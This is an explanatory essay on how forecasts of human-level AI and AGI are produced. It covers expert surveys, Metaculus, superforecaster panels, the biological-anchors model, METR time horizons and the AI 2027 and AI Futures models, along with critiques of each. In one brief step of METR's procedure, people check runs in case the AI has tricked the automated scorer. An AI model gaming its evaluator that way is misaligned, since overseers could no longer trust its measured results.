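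Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. The HLMI date would then be a date for desk work, and too early for HLMI as defined. Other answers from the 2023 round count against this. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 17 years a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home, sooner than their date for HLMI, though that question didn't require the machine to be cheaper than an electrician. When the team asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and then healthcare.

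Respondents may also have misread the full automation question as asking when employers will have replaced all workers, although they were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. If so, 2098 is too late a date for when full automation becomes feasible, and the HLMI date is the better guide to what machines will be able to do. It is hard to tell how many respondents made this mistake.

The order of the questions could matter too. Before asking about full automation, the team asks when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asks respondents to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. Respondents have therefore thought about hard cases by the time they reach the question about full automation. People answering the HLMI question may instead picture typical tasks and overlook the word "every". Some evidence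 for this comes from 2023, when respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, three years longer than they expected it to take to outperform people at everything. The two answers could be consistent, because a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still not solve one of these problems, but few respondents are likely to have had that in mind.

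If this is the explanation, the later date reflects more thought, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who has just answered 15 years for truck drivers and 40 for surgeons may feel obliged to give a much larger number for the last job to be automated, whatever they would have said if asked about it first.

The journal version of Grace and colleagues' paper, published in 2025, includes a third estimate that uses neither definition. The team asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would, at the same pace, need another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is only modest support for the earlier date, because a typical area may reach human level long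 before the slowest one does, and HLMI requires all of them. On the other hand, the projection assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

None of these explanations seems to account for the whole gap, so part of it probably comes from how the questions were worded. Most AI researchers have no settled view about when machines will be able to do everything, and they form one when asked. In that case, neither 2042 nor 2098 deserves much confidence. Changes between survey rounds are better evidence because the wording stays the same. The two dates moved in opposite directions from 2016 to 2022, then both moved earlier in each round from 2022 to 2024.

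Readers who see only one of the dates nearly always see the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### What changes when someone else does the averaging

As a remedy, Adamczewski pools the answers to the two questions with equal weight and reports one result. The table compares this with the original method, which Adamczewski reproduced for the 2023 round. The reproduced median for full automation is 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

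| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Pooling makes sense if the two questions imperfectly measure the same belief. If respondents thought the questions were about different events, such as desk work and all work, 2073 is not a forecast of either. Pooling does at least stop people from choosing whichever figure suits them.

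Adamczewski also replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass through all three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't do this, and some of the original fits were terrible. One person gave a 90% chance by 150 years from the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of the event not happening by then from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. The fitting rule allowed this because it treats the difference between 90% and 99.98% as no worse than the difference between 50% and 59.98%. Replacing the curves barely changed the combined result, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

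The method of averaging matters more. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the example with three respondents, the median is always the middle respondent's curve.

| Chance that it has happened | Mean of the three curves | Median of the three curves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 18 years | 20 years |
| 90% | 175 years | 66 years |

The 50% dates are close together, but the mean has a much wider range because it includes some of the optimist's early probability and some of the sceptic's late probability. Adamczewski found the same pattern in every part of the real data examined. This pattern explains why the original method put an 80% chance of full automation as late as 2843. A large minority of respondents give full automation almost no chance for centuries, and the mean can't get close to 100% without them.

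Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better and chose it largely for convenience. The median is probably the better measure of what a typical researcher thinks, but someone basing their own forecast on the survey has a good reason to prefer the mean, because disagreement among experts is a reason to be unsure.

Some statisticians recommend a third method, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to a probability of 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method on the survey because so many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer overrides all the others.

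### How far respondents disagree

Researchers' answers vary widely around the single date a survey reports. Among respondents asked in 2023 for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away. In Adamczewski's pooled figures, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automatable by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the average falls in between, where there are few answers.

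The graphs in the AI Impacts papers can make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval. It shows how precisely the team has measured the average, and it gets narrower as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as ever. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Many researchers may not know how divided their field is. When the team asked them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much".

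The answers are so far apart that most respondents must be badly wrong. Grace and colleagues point out that the average of many poor guesses can still be accurate, which works best when people make different mistakes that cancel out. Some of the AI researchers' mistakes are probably shared, because they read the same papers and use the same products, and the sudden shift in 2023 suggests that the same events influence many of them at once.

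The latest results also have limitations that a larger sample wouldn't fix. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds people to survey. These researchers see the newest systems first. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the 2042 date reflects opinion at the end of 2024.

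A newer but much smaller poll suggests that opinion has shifted since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, which may explain much of the difference from 2042.

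## How forecasting panels and platforms produce a date

Most people who answer an AI Impacts survey give their dates once and gain nothing by being right. The organisers of forecasting platforms and panels try to improve on this by defining the event in advance, asking people to revise their forecasts as things change, and scoring the forecasts once the outcome is clear. Forecasts of an event decades away have not yet been scored.

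### How a score works

A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

- If it rains, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it stays dry, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

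Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by saying 100%. A scoring rule that rewards honesty in this way is called "proper".

The forecasting website Metaculus uses a different proper rule, which its *Scores FAQ* explains. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so higher is better and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it 99% scores −4.6 and someone who gave it 99.9% scores −6.9. Their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998.

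Neither rule can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2040, because the outcome won't be known until AGI arrives or 2040 ends. Even then, a single result would be little evidence of the forecaster's skill. Anyone whose median date is the end of 2040 gives a 50% chance by then, and will get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Judging that forecaster would require their probabilities for other years, or their forecasts on many other questions.

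### The Metaculus question on general AI

Anyone can submit probabilities on Metaculus. Unlike users of a prediction market, they don't stake money, though some tournaments pay prizes. In August 2020 the site opened a question on when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. About 1,900 people have now made forecasts. The system must meet four conditions:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio, and have instructions to ask difficult questions that will expose the machine.
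2. With suitable robot hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent.
3. It averages at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many subjects.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

A single system has to do all this. It should be able to explain its exam answers, for example, or report on its progress while building the car, so a developer can't simply combine four specialised programs.

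Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market's copy of the question, has the full rules for settling it. A public demonstration would settle it, as would a credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the conditions, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Manifold's copy also has an older, stricter exam condition, with a minimum of 75% in every subject. The version on Metaculus in February 2026, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves, requires only the 90% average, so forecasts from different years don't refer to exactly the same event.

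Metaculus compares such rules to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the written text wherever they can, even if the result is odd. What the text requires could easily differ from what most people mean by AGI. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the conditions are both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do nearly any desk job would fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car. But an AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the conditions don't test long projects or original scientific ideas.

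A very capable AI might also fail the Turing test because its makers don't want it to impersonate people. GPT-4.5 passed in an experiment with five-minute conversations, but two hours gives a judge plenty of time to request something that companies train their chatbots to refuse, or just to ask whether the other party is a machine. On the other hand, one successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car, whereas an employer would want the AI to succeed nearly every time.

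### How the Metaculus date has moved

On a Metaculus date question, each forecaster draws a probability curve, which can combine up to five simpler curves. Metaculus pools these curves into a "community prediction" that gives recent forecasts more weight and limits the influence of outliers. The predicted date can therefore move because people have changed their minds or because different people have been active lately.

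| When | Median date for the first general AI system |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away |
| 2022 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | October 2031 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| After mid-May 2026 | 8 November 2030 |

The 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later figures come from copies of Metaculus pages, including Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* for March 2026.

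Most of the fall came in a single year, when the date moved more than 25 years earlier. It has since moved in both directions. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours put the community's forecast at a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, each two years later than a year before. The latest Metaculus forecast is earlier again, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. That range is somewhat narrower than in early 2025, when those dates were October 2026 and April 2038. The median forecast on an easier question about "weakly general" AI, without the robot condition, is September 2027.

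The community prediction has a good record on questions that have already closed. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But most of those questions were about ordinary events in the near future, and as 80,000 Hours says, skill at forecasting these may not carry over to something unprecedented and decades away. The people forecasting AGI on Metaculus also seem unusually interested in AI. Their errors are probably not independent, because after an initial period they can all see the community's date before entering their own.

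Metaculus's scoring gives forecasters little incentive to take care on this question, which doesn't close until 24 December 2199. The platform averages each person's score over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero, to stop people from gaming questions that can only resolve early in one direction. If general AI arrived in November 2030, only about 10 of the 179 years would count, so even someone who had kept a forecast in place since the beginning would retain about 6% of their average score up to then. Forecasters may still take great care, out of curiosity or pride.

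Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default. This matters more than it used to, because specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers don't yet know how far this ability extends to less ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AIs how one event would affect the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and the AIs did significantly worse.

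### The same question, different superforecasters

An organiser can recruit superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, instead of accepting anyone who volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity over the next century. Participants worked alone first, then argued in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers rewarded people for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

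For outcomes too distant to check, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had recommended. Forecasters predict what other good forecasters will say, so the organisers can score them immediately. This should reward careful thought if careful people tend to converge on the truth, but if they share a mistake, the best scores go to those who predict it.

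In the XPT, 33 superforecasters answered a question about AGI with much the same conditions as the one on Metaculus, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team that counts Eli Lifland among its leaders, gave the same event about a 28% chance by 2030. Part of this 18-year difference must be due to ChatGPT, which came out between the two forecasts. Samotsvety had also studied AI much more closely. Its earlier date may reflect greater knowledge, or it may reflect that people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to study it. The precise conditions make the two forecasts comparable but don't show which group is more likely to be right.

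### The LEAP panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. It includes more than 300 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the US population, but weighting doesn't correct for their being more interested in surveys than most Americans.

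Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement among the experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if someone could identify the best forecaster, that person's range of dates would probably be wide.

In its survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. All the answers below are medians for an 80% success rate.

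| | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' two medians imply an oddly sharp slowdown, with the horizon growing 2.3-fold in about eight months and then taking another three or four years to grow 2.4-fold. Medians can't show what any one panelist believed, but as in the AI Impacts surveys, people may answer differently when asked for a year than when asked for a quantity. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown, although superforecasters as a group had been even slower than AI experts to foresee recent progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a horizon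 of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year.

The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, close to the experts' 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. All three figures are based on the assumption that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Among people who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.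 Because these averages compare the same people, a change in who replied can't explain the rise. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, but 11% moved down by more than one.

### The misreported LEAP question

The institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario over a slow and a moderate one as the best description of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The institute's first report on LEAP, in November 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the question hadn't asked for that probability.

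Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the error. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. A panelist might think rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if it isn't. The average share to expect is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. This is the panelist's best answer because the institute scores by squared error. If it scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case.

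The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, said the error had no large effect on the results, and titotal accepted that one question out of 18 doesn't undermine the rest.

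The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what the panelists had in mind. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted having misread it. Many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original sentence may have been closer to their views than the corrected one. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which could lead panelists to treat fast progress as normal. titotal proposes asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then adding questions about the panel's votes for scoring.

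The panel's date for AGI has a milder form of the same problem. Panelists forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects the others to be slow to agree should give a date later than their own estimate of when AGI will arrive.

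## How trends are extended to a date

An extrapolation starts from a measured quantity, such as the price of computing or the length of task an AI can finish, whereas surveys and panels collect people's estimates of the date. The forecaster estimates how fast the quantity is changing, decides what level would be enough for the milestone, and calculates when the trend will reach it. Most of the disagreement is about that level and about whether the trend will keep its present shape.

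### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report that took up Moravec's comparison with the brain. Moravec had asked when computers would run as fast as a brain. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train an AI that would be "transformative", meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model had four inputs:

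1. how many operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020
2. how quickly better methods reduce that number
3. how quickly computing gets cheaper
4. how much the biggest spender will pay for one training run.

The first input is by far the most uncertain, and Cotra used biology to estimate it. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the first thirty years of life. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have performed about 10⁴¹. Between these extremes, Cotra estimated how much training an artificial neural network of roughly the brain's size would need, which depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. She gave each of these "anchors" a weight, with most of the weight in the middle, and kept 10% for the possibility that none of them would be enough.

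Forecasters turn an estimate of the operations needed into a date by projecting how many operations the largest budget could buy each year. They multiply the budget by the operations a dollar buys and by the gain from better methods. In round figures close to Cotra's, a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, operations per dollar and the efficiency of methods each double every two and a half years, and the largest budget is $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years. By 2040, operations per dollar and efficiency have each grown 256-fold and the budget is about $180 billion, which buys the equivalent of 1.2 × 10³³ operations with 2020 methods. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2040 is the chance that it needs no more than this number of operations. If it needs a thousand times as many, the date is about eight years later, or later still if budgets stop doubling, as Cotra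 expected they eventually would.

Cotra's median forecast was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would count as transformative, and that such an AI might need less training.

The lowest and highest anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast depended largely on the weight given to each anchor. New AI systems gave little direct evidence about which anchor was right. Forecasters have since turned to trends in what AI can do.

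### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend they use most is METR's time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed.
2. An AI attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. People check suspicious runs, in case the AI has tricked the scorer.
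3. METR fits a curve for the AI's chance of success against the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80%.

The curve is logistic, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same fraction. If that fraction is one half and an AI has even odds on a task that takes a person 16 hours, its odds are 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1, an 80% chance of success, on a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is four hours.

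A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works unattended, since the AI is usually several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

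METR is running short of tasks long enough to test the newest models. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

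Critics also object to the measure itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's human sample is very small and drawn from its own circles, and that the tasks are contrived. They require no cooperation and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and ordinary work. The trend may still be informative, because an unrealistic test can track real improvement, but these differences make it hard to say what horizon an AI would need to replace an engineer.

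### From a horizon to a year

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a required length is

t = d × log₂(H/h)

where h is the present horizon, H is the required one, and d is the doubling time. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about 3 hours. Suppose the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is 667 times as long, or 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, reaching it would take 37.5 months, until mid-2029.

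If instead each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential ("superexponential"), and n doublings take d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1. With the same starting figures, this comes to 25 months, or May 2028. The table also shows results for other doubling times and requirements.

| First doubling takes | Horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
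| 4 months | One work-year | Mid-2029 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | Three work-years | November 2029 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | One work-year | September 2031 | November 2029 |
| 7 months | Three work-years | August 2032 | March 2030 |

Tripling the requirement adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. Uncertainty about the present horizon matters even less, because the error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026, in a separate note), which is one doubling, or four months. The doubling time matters much more, since any error in it is multiplied by nine or ten.

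The doubling time in METR's data depends on the starting year. The 50% horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR finds similar trends at 80%. Extending these trends from April 2026 to a horizon of one work-year gives dates of about April 2031, August 2029 and July 2028. Anyone who uses the July 2028 date assumes a lasting change in 2024, when companies began training models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. The result also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's earlier, smaller set gave a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days rather than 131.

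Doubling the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AIs than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially. But leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may partly explain the speed of a trend fitted to those years.

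Past data don't determine the shape of the curve either. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four shapes that fit equally well. If the time horizon grows exponentially, it reaches 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 (95% range), while if its growth rate gently rises, the range is July 2028 to March 2032. METR prefers the exponential, which fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. It rejects an S-shaped curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing. That is a fair reason not to draw one, but it doesn't rule one out, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it begins to bend.

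### The timelines model behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic based their April 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder on this kind of extrapolation, using two methods. The first, "time horizon extension", started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about four and a half months. Jurkovic put the horizon that a superhuman coder would need at a month and a half, and Lifland put it at ten years because he thought real work was much messier than METR's tasks. They assigned about 40% probability to exponential growth and another 40% to growth in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. They then added some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the whole period to account for AI speeding up AI research.

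The forecasters preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They started from the date when AIs would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that METR designed. They then estimated how long AIs would take to get from solving such problems to doing an engineer's whole job, with a separate estimate for each remaining gap, such as handling much larger bodies of code.

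Most of the inputs were ranges. A program drew a random value from each range, calculated a date, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of dates. The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the result for factors the model left out, such as politics and the economy.

### titotal's critique

titotal, the blogger who later explained the error in the LEAP survey, is a computational physicist, and went through the published code in the summer of 2025. The most serious objection concerned the superexponential curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time, even an endless series of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first one. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. For dates after that, the formula returns complex numbers.

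The date that a superexponential curve gives depends little on where the curve starts, and so depends little on the measurement of AI's present ability. If the horizon in the April 2026 example had been 3 seconds instead of 3 hours, steady doubling would put the one-year horizon in April 2033, nearly four years later than before. On the superexponential curve, the date would move only from May 2028 to March 2029. A Reddit user ran the original code with the starting horizon cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

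titotal accepted that the curve might serve as an approximation over a short period, but thought the reasons for it were weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted this, since an amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, while a year's job takes experience. They had also pointed to the faster growth since 2024, which could equally be a one-off gain or a new, steady rate. One further argument, about companies releasing models sooner after training them, actually pointed the other way, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

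The model also left out some important uncertainty. It treated the starting horizon as exactly 15 minutes, although METR's graph had wide error bars, and it fixed the shrinkage at 10%, although this was one of the inputs that affected the date most. The "exponential" option wasn't exponential, because the allowance for AI speeding up research also covered it. Applying that allowance to past years implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

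The write-up of the second method included a curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores, but the code never used it. The forecasters had instead entered their own dates, some well outside the range the curve gave. Members of the team had also widely shared a graph as a picture of the forecast, but the model hadn't produced it.

In titotal's view, no model with so many adjustable parts could be trusted when fitted to only 11 data points. To show this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

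Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. Lifland had already put a revised version online, which treated the rate of shrinkage as uncertain, with dates that were roughly two years later. The two maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't change their medians much, but later amended this to say it plausibly would.

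They also asked what better model people should use. A reader who works on AI governance developed this defence, arguing that someone who ignores a flawed model and stays in the same job is still acting on an unstated view of the future. The reader added that there may be no plan that works well whether AGI is three years away or thirty, because the two cases call for different careers and policies. Other readers replied that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, who repeatedly forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

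Both sides have a point. The defence is a good reason to prepare for early dates, because preparing requires only that they have a meaningful probability, but it doesn't make a median of 2028 better supported than one of 2035. titotal objected mainly to the impression of precision, which may have helped persuade readers to change their lives.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a better argument for superexponential growth. It describes software projects that would take people months or years and that AIs had largely completed on their own. The AI writes tests, runs them, and keeps correcting its work until it passes. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes has no obvious limit on the length of task it can finish, so beyond some point each doubling of that length should be easier than the last. The post estimates that on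 software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% horizon was already about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. Self-correction gives the curve the mechanism that titotal found missing, but only for work where mistakes are easy to see.

### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It uses METR's horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) an automated coder would need, then simulates how quickly companies would reach that amount.

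| Version | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help expected from AI before it automates coding fully |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in METR's horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |

The December dates were later than the old model's mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation. titotal had criticised how the old model handled this speedup.

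In April the forecast dates moved earlier, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR's enlarged set of tasks showed faster growth, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

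Under the simple formula, cutting the doubling time from five and a half months to four brings the forecast date forward by roughly 14 months over 9.4 doublings, while lowering the requirement brings it forward by about six. Most of the revision therefore depended on whether METR's recent data points reflected a lasting change in pace, and METR's staff were warning at the time that those points were very noisy. The group also had evidence from Anthropic's coding product, which had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue within nine months. Some researchers at AI companies whom the group respected expected automation even sooner, but the group gave their opinions only a little weight.

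By August the forecasters had become dissatisfied with METR's horizons as a basis for the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that different views on superexponential growth lead to vastly different dates. The group added two other ways of estimating the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies.

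A simple version of the uplift method works like the horizon formula. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so the forecaster extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift at the arrival of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

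The weakest part of the forecast is now the trend's starting value, where previously it was the endpoint. In a METR study, AI sped programmers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4. Starting the trend at 1.2 moves the forecast date to May 2029, and starting it at 4 moves the date to September 2027. The doubling time also depends heavily on the employees' answers, which had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After a correction for one unusually strong model, those answers imply a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, who thought it was longer.

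All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the forecasts are not independent, because each method sets the requirement for an automated coder within the same model of growing effective compute, and the same people choose the inputs.

The forecasters are still very uncertain about the dates. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range from the same model ran from June 2027 to October 2070. In November 2026, the group brought its dates forward again after METR's report on Anthropic.

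### Shorter horizons on real work

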